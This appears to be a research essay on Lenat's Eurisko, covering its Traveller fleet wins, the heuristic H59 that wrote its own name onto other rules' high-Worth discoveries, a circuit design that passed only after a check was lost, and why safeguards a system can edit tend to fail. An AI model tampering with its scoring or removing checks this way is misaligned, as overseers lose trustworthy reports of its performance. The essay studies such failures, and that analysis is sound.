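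The printed code also shows where the credit tags came from. H1's action included an instruction to write "CreditTo H1" on the tasks it proposed, so it was normal for a heuristic to put its own name down for credit. H59 differed because it put its name on findings that other rules had made. The tag was text in a slot that Eurisko routinely edited. In one of the variants of H1 from 29 March, the program had replaced the name H1 with H1-1, another new variant, in the formula for scoring conjectures, so the copy scored its conjectures partly by another rule's Worth. Eurisko made this change in the same way as it changed the 13 to a 5 in the printing command.

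### Mathematics, Lisp and circuits

Lenat applied Eurisko to eight subjects, including the wargame. In mathematics it started with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics, which covered most of what AM's 243 had done. After about 500 hours it had considered another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who inspected those 200 agreed. They included 11 useful heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics came from the observation that multiplying is quick but finding every way to factorize a number is slow. Under this heuristic, a program that is going to run an operation backwards even once should first look for a fast way to do so. Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to mathematics, and Lenat suspected that little was left that was easy to find in so old a subject.

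Eurisko had units for about 200 common Lisp functions, including EQUAL, which tests whether two things have the same contents, and EQ, a faster test of whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko conjectured that whatever passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and a heuristic suggested trying EQ first to save time. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster, which exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp. Eurisko also replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code, which occasionally helped but more often introduced errors.

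Eurisko then worked out which objects can be equal only if they are identical, and so arrived at atoms, the basic symbols from which Lisp builds everything else. It began overwriting part of the data that Lisp keeps for each atom, which damaged the system it was running on. Lenat joked about the parallel with humankind and added that, once Eurisko could do this, it was hard to prevent. Nothing in his account suggests that the program gained any score from this. Even so, the episode is evidence against the idea that a search is harmless until someone acts on its output, because here the damage came from running the candidates.

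Circuit design took ten times as much computing as fleet design, and Lenat judged it the only other subject in which Eurisko found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. The aim was to design three-dimensional chips. Eurisko began with single regions of material and soon reinvented standard parts such as the silicon diode. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer who advised on the work, then had it design with paths of current instead of regions. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. The best known was a device of seven small regions that computed the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time.

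Eurisko also designed a remarkably small flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. It laid out its designs on a rectangular grid, and the code that checked a region's neighbours first checked that the neighbour was on the grid. These checks were joined by AND, and one of Eurisko's heuristics recommended splitting any definition of that form and studying the parts separately. When Eurisko did this, it lost the edge check, and a region at the right-hand edge now had the region at the far left as its neighbour. The flip-flop worked only because of that false connection.

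People who examined the design found the fault and realised that the circuit could work if someone built it as a strip, gave it a half-twist and joined the ends. The design had looked good because Eurisko had altered the code that checked it. This comes close to evaluation tampering, although the change came from a general heuristic for exploring definitions and the design played no part in it.

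## The fleets that won the 1981 and 1982 tournaments

Eurisko's flip-flop looked good until people examined the drawing. Its wargame fleets faced a harder test, because Lenat played them against strangers in a tournament whose rules neither he nor the program had written.

### The contest

Traveller is a science-fiction game published by Game Designers' Workshop. In its Trillion Credit Squadron contest, each entrant had a trillion credits to spend on warships. Well over a hundred pages of rules set the cost and effect of every component. Entrants chose about 50 parameters for each ship and grouped up to 100 ships into a fleet. Every choice involved trade-offs. Thicker armour, for example, used up money and added weight, and a heavier ship dodged less well unless it also had bigger engines and more fuel.

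The organisers set extra conditions each year. A player copied out the 1981 conditions in *CT Only*, a forum discussion of the tournaments. Ships could use technology up to level 12 on the game's scale, and a fleet could have at most 200 pilots. The fleet also had to be able to refuel from a gas giant and make a "jump-3", a leap of a set distance between stars.

Players had little to decide once a battle began. In the 1995 mailing-list exchange *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues), one player complained that an admiral mostly chose which ships to put in the line, which to hold in reserve and what to shoot at. Lenat picked the game partly because the designs of the two fleets settled most battles in advance.

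The 1981 contest had six knockout rounds and took place over the July 4 weekend at the Origins convention in San Mateo, California. Nobody connected with Eurisko had ever played or watched the game. Lenat wrote that the win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. That may be a slight overstatement, because the hobby blog *Note to Self* (2025) lists three Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments that year, with three different winners and no play-off. The blogger still thinks Lenat would have beaten the other two winners, since both had conventional fleets.

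A conventional fleet had about 20 enormous ships. The game's designers believed this was the best design because they had used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of purchases when costs and benefits rise in proportion to the amount bought. Many effects in the rules weren't proportional. For example, thick enough armour made a ship immune to a whole class of weapon. That may be why the model missed what Eurisko found.

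### Learning from simulated battles

Lenat typed in 146 units for the game, covering weapons, kinds of damage and general ideas such as "game" and "battle". One of them, PlayTravellerFleetBattle, had no examples, so a general heuristic added a task to the Games agenda to find some. Each example required two fleets and a simulated battle between them. Eurisko therefore began simulating battles to fill an empty slot, just as it had earlier collected perfect squares.

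Lenat supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the designers thought best. Eurisko could change features such as the number of ships, their size and their weapons, and it used the game's rules to reject illegal fleets before simulating them. Lenat also wrote three heuristics for running the battles. They checked whether a battle was over, projected a winner when one side's lead kept growing, and called a draw when neither side's strength changed for several rounds.

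After each battle, Eurisko compared the two fleets and proposed many rules, each of which would have favoured the winner on its own. If the winning fleet had thicker armour and fewer lasers, for example, one rule would favour thick armour and another would favour few lasers. Eurisko first checked the rules against its records of past battles. If both survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the other, one with thick armour and many lasers and one with thin armour and few lasers, and had them fight.

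Sometimes the results went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different fleet next, because a circle was a sign that small changes were no longer helping.

The changes were random at first. Then patterns appeared, showing that more ships, more armour and smaller ships were better. Eurisko turned these patterns into heuristics that limited which changes it tried next, so the search narrowed as it went. The heuristics were specific to both ship design and the 1981 rules.

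By the time Lenat wrote his 1983 paper, Eurisko had spent 1300 hours of processor time on the fleets. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles, each lasting between two and thirty minutes. These figures are consistent, since 1300 hours over 10,000 battles averages just under eight minutes each. Lenat had earlier put the time at roughly 500 hours, so the 1300 hours probably include work for the 1982 tournament. Lenat went through the results every morning and weeded out rules he thought were bad, and he claimed 60 per cent of the credit for himself.

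### The 96 ships

The game's publisher printed the 1981 fleet in its magazine, so this part of the story doesn't depend on Lenat's memory. A copy circulated among players, and it almost exactly matches the numbers and sizes that a contributor who had the magazine gave in *HG Starships*.

| Class | Number | Size in tons | Agility | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Armoured missile ship |
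| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Tanker |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carrier of one very large gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Killer of small agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | Ship that is almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Unclear |

At the listed prices these ships cost 1.23 trillion credits, which was over the trillion-credit budget, but the rules gave a discount for building in series. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a 2024 forum discussion, a player rebuilt the main ship from the rulebook and found that each copy cost 80 per cent of the list price, plus a single charge of 21 per cent of that price for the whole class. At those rates, all six classes together cost about 998.6 billion credits, just inside the limit. A garbled listing would be unlikely to come so close to the limit.

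The fleet's strength was its 75 main ships. Each was a "buffered planetoid", a hollowed-out asteroid with much of the rock left in place. This design was cheap, and the rock added armour at no extra cost. The ships had an armour rating of 18, and players in collins355's discussion thread, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, think that only a meson gun could destroy one. The large version of that weapon was a spinal mount, a gun built along the whole length of a ship, and the rules allowed only one per ship. Twenty giant ships could therefore fire at most twenty effective shots in each exchange, however many smaller guns they had.

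The main ships saved space by carrying most of their fuel outside the hull. A jump-3 needs fuel equal to about 30 per cent of a ship's size, but these ships kept only 555 tons inside, or 5 per cent. They carried the rest in a drop tank that they could discard before fighting. This freed about a quarter of the hull for other things. The ships would have been stranded after the battle, but the tournament ended when the battle did.

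The ships also carried weapons that were hardly meant to be fired. Each had some 50 batteries, mostly small missile launchers, and Lenat explained that the single laser among them was there to absorb damage. A player in the 1995 exchange guessed that the many feeble guns served the same purpose, because the defender chose which system in a category a hit destroyed, so even a useless gun could protect the others.

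The specialised ships came from an accident. In one simulation a bad fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that the nearly victorious enemy kept missing it, round after round. Eurisko turned this into a rule to include one such ship in every fleet. A very general heuristic then set off a search for something that could destroy a ship of that kind. The search produced a slow hulk with the best possible aiming computer and one enormous accelerator gun. Most players ignored that weapon because it did nothing to thick armour, but it was very easy to aim.

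Lenat's description of the fleet is looser than the printed list. He wrote of one evasive ship and a couple of killers, but the list has seven evasive ships and three killers. He said that the evasive ship had no offensive power, but the listed Wasp carries missiles. He gave the killer no armour, but the list rates its armour at 11. These differences don't change how the tactic worked. The Bee's purpose remains unclear, though players suspect it was there to spend the last of the money.

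### Five exchanges of fire

Lenat described the most common course of a tournament battle in these numbers:

| Point in the battle | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After 1 exchange | 81 | 15 |
| After 2 exchanges | 70 | 11 |
| After 4 exchanges | 46 | 1 |
| After 5 exchanges | not given | 0 |

In the first exchange, most of the opposing large ships sank one ship each, for a total of 15, and Eurisko's fleet sank five of the large ships. Eurisko's fleet could sustain losses at that three-to-one rate.

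Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law, a formula for attrition from the First World War. In its usual form, a side's strength is the killing rate of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a bigger side fires more shots and also takes longer to destroy. The 20 giants sank 15 ships in the first exchange, or 0.75 each, which gives a strength of 0.75 × 20² = 300. If the 75 armoured ships did all the fighting for Eurisko, their killing rate was one giant per 15 ships, which gives 75² ÷ 15 = 375. Eurisko's fleet could therefore be expected to win even though each of these ships was about one-eleventh as deadly as a giant.

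The later figures are probably rounded. Eleven giants with one effective shot each per exchange could sink at most 22 ships in two exchanges, but Lenat's figure is 24.

The organisers also restored the winner's fleet to its original state after each round, so a player who had lost 50 ships started the next round with all 96. In a campaign, where damage carries over, the same fleet would have looked much worse.

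Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. The next opponents gave up within a round or two. Tournament battles usually took two to four hours, but most of Eurisko's took a few minutes.

### The threat that ended the final

The runner-up was harder to beat because he had also brought heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, though his fleet was less extreme than Eurisko's. Lenat thought the game suited Eurisko because people had barely explored its possibilities, and most entrants' fleets support this. But nothing in Lenat's account suggests that the runner-up had a similar program, so at least one person seems to have reached the main idea without one.

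The finalist had neither a very agile ship nor anything that could hit one. The rules let a player move ships out of the line and repair them while others held it. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only his evasive ship in the line, repair all the others and start the battle again. He could repeat this until a battle was going his way, and then let it finish. The finalist did a few calculations and surrendered.

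The unhittable ship won the final without being used. Lenat was a little disappointed that no other entrant had brought one, because Eurisko had designed the killers in case somebody did.

### The 1982 rules and a different fleet

The organisers banned repairs during battle, which made the evasive ship nearly worthless. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat describes two more changes, both aimed at tactics he linked to R7, the heuristic for letting one thing fill two roles.

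One tactic used warships as tankers. When ships in the front line took moderate damage, they changed places with the undamaged tankers behind them. The rules had always allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation, when they had little left except tankers. From 1982 the exchange was no longer instant. Lenat says the rules required a minimum share of tonnage to stay back from the battle as tankers. The 1981 rule, as players quote it, required only that ships holding a tenth of the fleet's fuel be able to refuel it, so he may have been describing another rule or remembering this one loosely.

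The other tactic gave fighters just enough equipment to travel to the battle without a carrier, and they discarded it on arrival. Eurisko found this tactic more or less by accident and did not rate it highly, so a person had to recognize its value. The new rules banned such fighters.

Other changes had nothing to do with Lenat. The technology limit rose by one level a year, and a player replying to doomhunk in *Eurisko & Trillion Credit Squadron Tournaments* remembered the organisers announcing such limits years ahead. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for 1982 came out only a week or so before the contest, and that such short notice in 1981 would not have given the program enough time to settle on a winning fleet.

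By Lenat's account, Eurisko was able to win again in 1982 because some of what it had learned was general. Many of its design rules were now useless or illegal, but one that survived was to "go for a nearly—but not quite—extreme solution" in almost every fleet design decision. The 1981 fleet had followed this rule throughout. Its main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships where 100 were allowed. The ships carried one of each small weapon instead of none or many. Carrying one laser instead of none has an obvious benefit, because a hit can then destroy the laser instead of something useful.

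Using this heuristic, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour. They still carried no large weapons, although the new rules had made those much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at the fleet for its lack of big guns, as they had in 1981, and now also for its lack of armour. Eurisko won again, at the University of Maryland's campus in Baltimore, and the opponent in the final again resigned without firing.

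Eurisko won again in 1982 by a new method after the organisers wrote rules that blocked its old one. That kind of result would suggest the program had an aim, but Lenat redirected it by setting it to work on the new rules.

The evidence for 1982 is also much thinner. Neither Pete nor *Note to Self* could find a listing of the second fleet, so almost everything known about it comes from Lenat. His claim that the heuristic carried over rests on one case, and nobody ran the program without the heuristic for comparison.

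### The ships that sank themselves

In retellings of the 1982 win, Eurisko's damaged ships destroyed themselves so that they would not slow the fleet. This detail comes from a single clause in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, where Lenat remarked that the new rules had opened more loopholes than they closed, and that one of these involved a damaged ship that "fired on (and sunk) itself" to keep the fleet agile.

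Sinking one's own damaged ship makes sense if the rules rated a fleet by its slowest ship. Suppose a fleet has 90 ships with an agility of 6, and a hit cuts one ship's agility to 1. The whole fleet then counts as 1, and sinking the damaged ship restores it to 6. Pete suggests this mattered because the more agile fleet had a better chance of choosing the range at which to fight, though he says this is a guess.

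Players who know the rules doubt the story. One replied to Pete that the published game had no rule for scuttling a ship, and concluded that a referee must have allowed it on the day. In *Cleon Class Battlerider*, a player calls the tactic alleged because no fleet listing supports it, and recalls that Lenat first claimed it years after the event. That recollection is wrong, since Lenat's paper appeared in 1983.

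The doubters have a better argument in Lenat's wording. He wrote that a loophole "involved" such a ship, but not that Eurisko found the loophole or that any ship sank itself in a tournament battle. The final ended without a shot, and he does not describe the earlier rounds. The safest reading is that either the program or a person on Lenat's side spotted the possibility while preparing for the 1982 tournament.

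### How the two fleets got mixed up

Later accounts often mix up the two fleets. Johnson's 1984 article, Lenat's paper and the printed list agree that most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In 2009 Malcolm Gladwell talked to Lenat and described the fleet in *The New Yorker* as a vast number of small ships with powerful weapons but no defence or mobility. Lenat recalled that "they just sat there".

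The 1981 ships were slow and thickly armoured, while the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. Neither fleet relied on powerful weapons. A fleet of small, slow, unarmoured ships with powerful weapons therefore matches neither year. Calling the ships small is also misleading, because a ship of 11,100 tons was small only compared with its rivals.

Players have misremembered the fleets in the same way. One who replied to doomhunk remembered small, agile ships winning in 1981 and armoured ones in 1982, which is roughly the reverse of what happened. These errors don't cast doubt on the wins, but details found only in recollections from decades later deserve little weight. The 1981 list and the two 1983 papers are more reliable.

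### Loopholes and intentions

Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found anomalies and unrealistic loopholes in the rules, and that few of its findings applied to real naval design.

His best example concerns crews. When a ship took a crew hit, the rules cut its crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit reduced 101 to 100, which was still enough, and so did nothing. (None of the crew sizes in the 1981 list is 101, although the list leaves out one class, so the trick may belong to the second fleet.)

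This looks like specification gaming, but Lenat responded to that complaint by saying that his goal was to win the tournament, not to break new ground in warfare. A tournament rewards whoever does best under its rules, and these rules were published.

The tactics strayed from the rule writers' intentions to different degrees. A rough test is whether someone could reword a rule, keep its purpose, and make the tactic disappear. Rewording would remove the crew trick. If each hit removed half the crew, the rule would still represent casualties, and 101 people would be no better than 102. The swarm of armoured ships could be removed only by changing what armour costs or what it stops. A player who buys 75 sturdy ships instead of 20 fragile giants has understood the game, as the runner-up also had.

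The tactic of repairing behind an unhittable ship is closer to the crew trick. Pete considers the main fleet faithful to both the letter and the spirit of the rules, but calls the lifeboat tactic "a loophole exploit that is way over the line", though he thinks a lawyer could have defended it.

Players argue most about the drop tanks. One told Pete that the organisers should have disqualified the fleet because its ships could not jump home, and so met the jump requirement only technically. Another replied that the rule required the squadron to be capable of jump-3, which it was, and that nothing required it to leave again. The second player added that realism is a poor standard for a game in which ships never run out of missiles, and that organisers should write down any conditions they want met in advance.

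In the 1995 exchange, a player explained how he would beat the fleet in a proper campaign. He would shoot off the drop tanks, withdraw to a safe distance, and wait 30 days for the ships to run out of fuel and surrender. He then admitted that this was irrelevant to a one-off tournament.

Lenat reports that the organisers were chagrined, and they rewrote the rules, which suggests that he had won in a way they hadn't intended. But they let the win stand, printed the fleet in their magazine and made Eurisko an honorary admiral. They may have considered the win legitimate but not wanted it repeated.

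Lenat told Johnson that after the second win the organisers asked him not to compete again, and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. His own paper, revised in October 1982, still describes the 1983 contest as upcoming, with a new ban on drop tanks, so the request must have come later. Some players remember a ban and others a friendly agreement. One of them, writing to doomhunk, didn't find the request surprising either way. He compared the situation to an office softball league discovering that one of its teams was the New York Yankees. He wrote that the contest existed so that people could have fun, and Lenat had used it as a computer science experiment with the other players as subjects.

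The only intention the fleets may have violated was the organisers' hope for an enjoyable weekend, which was not written in the rules. Lenat got what he wanted from the search, so the fleets are weak evidence that a search can work against the person who runs it.

The fleets are better evidence that whether a search causes problems can depend on what its rules are used for. Suppose a navy had treated the same 146 units as a model of real combat and asked for the best fleet. Eurisko, with no change to the program, would have run the same battles and returned the same ships, including any with 101 people aboard to exploit a rounding rule. The navy would then have had a serious problem. Lenat avoided that problem because he wanted to beat the rulebook itself.

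## The rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Eurisko could not rewrite the rulebook that its fleets exploited, but it could change its own scores, because they were numbers in slots and its heuristics worked by editing slots.

### A Worth of 999

H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko made, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1000. An ordinary rule such as H2, which deleted unproductive rules, had a Worth of 700 in March 1981. Lenat examined H59 with some excitement and "could not understand at first what it was doing that was so terrific". He then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

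This is evaluation tampering, as if the boy in the school example had added his name to the chart beside every long book another child had finished.

Lenat describes the whole episode, including the repair, in one paragraph. He doesn't print H59's code, name the heuristic that created it or say how long it took to reach 999. The rule's number gives a rough date. Lenat's log shows Eurisko going through its heuristics on 20 March 1981, when the numbers ran only up to H12. Lenat later typed in H61, H62 and H63 for the wargame, and other wargame units date from early June. If he numbered the rules in order, H59 appeared that spring, shortly before the first tournament. According to White_Flame, outsiders could not check the story for decades because Lenat's files were behind a password until his death.

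### Three versions of the story

Johnson told the story again in 1984, after interviewing Lenat. The wiki page on Eurisko at the forum LessWrong gives a third version.

| Account | What the rule marked | Where its name went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat | New conjectures with high Worth | Among the discoverers | A Worth of 999 |
| Johnson | New concepts with the highest Worth | The MyCreator slot | A Worth that kept rising |
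| LessWrong | Other useful heuristics | In the place for the creator | More frequent use of the rule |

The first two versions mostly agree, because Eurisko stored each conjecture as a unit, which made it a new concept with its own slots. They may differ on what happened to the true discoverer. MyCreator was meant for a single name, so a new name there might have replaced the old one. A list of discoverers could hold several names, as the CreditTo tags in the log did. Lenat's phrase "one of the discoverers" implies that H59 added its name without removing the others. He saw the rule himself, so his version is more reliable.

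Neither early account supports the claim that H59 marked heuristics. Its high Worth could plausibly have led Eurisko to use it more often, but Lenat doesn't report this.

In both early accounts, H59 did the same thing from the start, and only its score changed. Johnson also wrote that the heuristic "in effect, had learned how to cheat", but "learned" suggests that the rule got better at something.

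### An illustration with two rules

Eurisko's formula for rewarding a discoverer is unknown, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose each rule listed on a finding gains a tenth of the amount by which the finding's Worth exceeds 500, or loses a tenth of the shortfall. Two rules start with a Worth of 500. The working rule makes three findings, with Worths of 900, 800 and 300, which change its own Worth by +40, +30 and −20. The signing rule finds nothing, but adds its name to every finding with a Worth above 700.

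| | Working rule | Signing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three findings | 500 | 500 |
| After, with true entries only | 550 | 500 |
| After, if the signing rule adds its name | 550 | 570 |
| After, if its name replaces the true one | 480 | 570 |

The signing rule overtakes the rule that makes the findings because it never adds its name to a poor one. The gap widens when good findings are rare. About one in five concepts in Eurisko's mathematics was good. If one finding in five rates 900 and the rest rate 300, the rule that makes them loses 40 points over five findings and the signing rule gains 40. A rule that behaved like H59 could therefore score higher than any rule that searched and risked poor findings.

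The false entries could also lead to more of them. A rule's Worth helped decide how early it ran on a task, and rules that went first were more likely to run before the task's time or memory ran out. A higher Worth could therefore give H59 more runs, more false entries and a still higher Worth. Eurisko had chosen to generalize H12 because it succeeded constantly. H59's record showed the same constant success, so the program might have created new rules from it too, though Lenat reports none.

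### The parts were already there

A small change to an existing rule could have produced a rule like H59. H1 already contained a test for results with high Worth and an instruction to sign the tasks it proposed. A rule that kept the test and the signature but lost the steps between them would behave much like H59. This is a guess about H59's origin, but the log shows Eurisko altering signatures by accident.

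At Task 153, Eurisko made a copy of H1 by editing the instruction that adds tasks to the agenda. It had randomly chosen which slot to edit. In the printed result, the copy labels its tasks "CreditTo H1-2", the name of a different copy.

Eurisko had earlier changed H1-2 to look for a different kind of specialization, but the edited instruction still contained the name H1. As a result, when H1-2 later proposed a task, the credit tag listed H1.

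The log also suggests that a rule could gain Worth without producing anything of value. Between Tasks 143 and 200, Eurisko only made and examined copies of H1, and H1's own Worth rose from 705 to 713. The log doesn't include the reason. The gain was small, but it came before any of the copies had proved useful.

The program was also unlikely to remove H59 by itself, because H2 deleted only rules with a very low Worth and H59 had a very high one. Lenat was the remaining check. He rewarded heuristics that he understood and liked, and at first H59 was not one of them, so its high Worth probably came from the program's own accounting.

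### Why a safeguard inside the program would not hold

One remedy would be to have the code that records discoverers check that a rule took part in the finding before naming it, but in Eurisko that check would have been more Lisp code that heuristics could edit. When Lenat wrote his 1983 paper, about half of the program's own functions already had units, which he had created partly so that Eurisko could modify its own behaviour.

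One of Eurisko's general rules was to replace a function g with f wherever possible if f could often do the same job with fewer resources. A crediting routine without the check runs faster and gives the same answer nearly every time, so this rule would favor removing the check to save time, even if no heuristic targeted the check itself.

Eurisko also loosened tests by dropping one of their conditions, and a safeguard is usually one such condition. For example, dropping the second condition from "enter the name if the rule claims the finding and took part in it" leaves "enter the name if the rule claims the finding". The flip-flop design had lost its edge check in a similar way.

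If heuristics had been able to edit the check, scoring would have favoured edits that broke it, because those would have let some rule collect undeserved credit and rise. Strengthening the check would have earned no rule any credit. A second check to guard the first would have had the same problem, because heuristics could have edited that too.

These are ways a safeguard could have failed, but Lenat doesn't describe one that did. He wrote that this kind of "finessing" was particularly difficult to prevent, and that the rules "would have access to any safeguards we might try to implement". The second remark is conditional, so it doesn't show that Eurisko ever disabled a safeguard. Lenat may have tried some that failed, or he may have foreseen the difficulty.

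### What the protected code did and did not cover

Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He doesn't list what he put in it, which matters because H59, as he describes it, wrote a name in a record without changing any code. Protecting code stops a rule like that only if the protected code also controls which rules can write such names.

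One way to do this would be to have the protected code, rather than the heuristics, keep track of which rule was running and enter its name. That would stop H59 and accidents like the one with H1-2. Eurisko's rules normally stored values through a function named PUT, which could also record how the program had justified a value, so PUT was a natural place for this change. Lenat doesn't say whether he used it this way.

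Even a perfect record of which rule made each discovery would not stop a rule from inflating the ratings of its discoveries. H1's code set the Worth of the conjectures it made, so a mutated version could give every conjecture a Worth of 999 and still correctly record itself as the creator.

The log shows how easily Eurisko changed a rule's Worth. It made seven copies of H1 that differed from the original only in Worth. The original's Worth was just over 700, and the copies' values were between 127 and 573. They were all lower because the program was specializing. In a run nine days later, it tried to generalize a rule with a Worth of 150 and gave the copy 814. Eurisko destroyed that copy, but only because it otherwise matched the original.

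Lenat could also have moved the rating of discoveries into the protected code, but then he would have had to decide in advance what makes a conjecture good, and he wanted the program to be able to improve on his judgment.

The "protected" code may also have been vulnerable. Lenat doesn't say how he enforced the protection, or whether it covered the underlying Lisp system. If the protected code ran in that same system, a rule that overwrote the data for Lisp's atoms, as Eurisko did in its work on programming, could have broken the code without editing it.

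Lenat lost little by adding the lock, since Eurisko's edits to its own control code had never worked. He blamed this partly on the program's "inadequate mastery of programming". The paper doesn't report whether anything like H59 appeared after the repair.

### The rule that condemned machine-made rules

Lenat thought his second example was even stranger. During what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program, Eurisko made a heuristic according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made and was among the first that the program deleted, so the problem, Lenat wrote, "solved itself".

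He considered this lucky, and it may have been. Suppose Eurisko had 300 machine-made heuristics and deleted them in random order. On average about 150 others would have gone before the rule reached itself, and the chance of its being among the first ten would have been one in thirty. (Lenat gives a count of over 300 only for 1982, and he doesn't date this episode.)

The order may not have been random, though. When Eurisko went back over H1's copies in the March log, it began with the newest, H1-42, and worked backwards. If it chose rules to delete the same way, a rule it had just made would have come up for deletion almost at once.

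H59 and this rule both acted on Eurisko's machinery instead of on mathematics or ships, and neither did anything useful. H59 ended up with nearly the highest score in the program, while this rule lasted only a short time. Their outcomes differed because of how each rule's action affected the rule itself.

### Rules that triggered themselves

Johnson describes "mutant" heuristics that did little except cause themselves to run again, which put the program into an endless loop. Such rules are easy to create by accident. A heuristic runs when its condition holds, so if its action makes the condition true again, nothing stops it. For example, the rule "if there is a new unit, make a variant of it" would never finish.

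The log of 20 March has a milder case, caused by H1 meeting its own condition. On the first pass Eurisko made five copies of H1. On the second pass H1 and all five copies each produced a recommendation to specialize H1, so the program recorded six nearly identical conjectures and made 37 more copies. By Task 259, 42 of the 61 new units it had created were versions of H1. One differed from the original only in that its short label was missing the word "a". Another belonged to the class of rules that Eurisko ran on units it was about to delete.

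Eurisko also repeated work that had achieved nothing. Between Tasks 224 and 272, it tried ten times to specialize two units, English and ProtoConjec, and gave the same reason each time.

The program had some defence against loops. It recorded the average time and memory that each function used, and how much they varied, so it could detect when a function was running suspiciously long, even if the code contained no obvious loop. The same records exposed new heuristics whose quick relevance test took longer than the slow test it was meant to avoid. Lenat reports that this happened many times.

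These records worked because the rules did not write them. A looping rule used up processor time whether or not its code mentioned time. H59, by contrast, wrote part of the record that set its score.

### Changes that broke Lisp code

When Eurisko worked on Lisp, its mistakes were more destructive but also easier to see. Besides replacing the equality test EQUAL with the faster EQ, it learned to replace APPEND with NCONC. Both functions join two lists, but APPEND copies the first list, while NCONC saves time by altering it. Any other part of the program that was using that list then gets extra items on the end.

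Eurisko eventually defined a class of Lisp functions that were fast but dangerous, a concept Lenat considered useful for programmers. It also created a heuristic from the errors that followed when it removed conditions from tests. In some tests, the order of the conditions matters. A test might first check that something is a list and then examine the list's first item. Without the first check, the second can fail on anything that isn't a list. The new heuristic recommended dropping conditions only where the order makes no difference, and not where AND means "do in sequence".

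The program could learn from some of the damage it caused, at least when the damage produced an error. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is far more likely to break something than to improve it.

### What the scores kept

Heuristics suggested what Eurisko should change, and the slots limited what could go where. But in Lenat's account and in the log, the program chose edits without predicting how they would affect the scoring. The edits produced the useless H12′, dozens of near-copies of H1, a rule that called for its own deletion, rules that looped, and changes that damaged Lisp. They also produced H59, and nothing suggests that H59 came from a different kind of process.

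Unlike the other faulty rules, H59 looked good in Eurisko's records. H12′ looked bad because Eurisko counted how often it proved relevant, a looping rule used too much time, and broken Lisp code caused errors. H59 had a long list of excellent discoveries, just as a brilliant rule would. Any system that prefers high scores will keep such a rule, however the rule got its score.

That explanation doesn't require H59 to have had a purpose, although whether the rule counts as an agent is a separate question. Lenat could have tested the explanation by locking the discoverers' lists and leaving H59 running. Its Worth should then have stopped rising, because the rule did nothing else. If H59 or its descendants had reached a high Worth by some other route, selection of a single lucky edit would not have been enough to explain it. Lenat reports no such experiment.

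The evidence for the explanation is also narrow. Lenat describes one self-promoting rule, which he chose because it was strange. He doesn't say how many others arose, or how many harmful rules he deleted in the mornings before they could rise or fall on their own.

Lenat may have missed other rules that took credit for discoveries they hadn't made. He noticed H59 because its score was nearly the highest possible and he wanted to know what made it so good. A rule that put its name on only an occasional good discovery might have settled at a score of around 700, among dozens of ordinary heuristics that he had no particular reason to inspect.

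## How much Lenat contributed, and what the recovered source code can settle

Lenat wrote Eurisko, ran it, entered its fleets in the tournaments and wrote the papers on which most later accounts rely. He chose which of its rules to inspect and which to tell the public about. Until 2023, no outsider could compare his papers with the code.

### What sixty per cent covered

Lenat claimed 60 per cent of the credit for the fleets and gave Eurisko 40, adding that "neither party could have won alone". He did not explain how he arrived at the numbers, and he reported no run in which Eurisko designed fleets without his help, so the split is an impression and is less informative than what he did.

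Lenat typed in the 146 units that held the game's rules and design limits. He supplied the starting fleet and steered Eurisko to the game by selecting the Games topic with a cursor. The program also had a stock of operators for changing a fleet.

The starting fleet did not contain the winning design. Its twenty ships were fairly fast, with moderate armour and one huge gun each, whereas most of the winning ships were slow and heavily armoured and had only small weapons. The operators supplied more of the answer, since a program that can vary the number and size of ships will arrive at a swarm if swarms keep winning.

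The 146 unit names that Lenat lists include Juggernaut, Missler and Scooter, which look like kinds of ship, though he doesn't explain them. If Scooter was a small, fast craft, then Lenat had already given the program something like the lifeboat that nobody could hit, and Eurisko discovered only how useful it was.

Lenat probably contributed most during the runs. He reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, which comes to a little more than a hundred reviews over 1300 hours, with about 90 battles between reviews. Each time he deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He also corrected mistakes in the design rules. He believed Eurisko would eventually have corrected these mistakes itself, but only after wasting a great deal of time.

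A heuristic survived if it did well in battle and Lenat didn't remove it as undesirable, so it is hard to tell how good the program's judgment was. The published heuristics are also a poor guide to how Eurisko would have behaved unsupervised, because Lenat was less likely to approve of a strange rule, even an effective one.

Lenat also edited Eurisko's work outside the wargame. Eurisko discovered most of its concepts in number theory, but Lenat then "hand-smoothed" them, for example by replacing a correct but slow method of factorizing numbers with a fast one. He also got the program working in the first place by splitting its heuristics into small slots. Before that, Lenat said, "for the first five years, nothing good came out of it".

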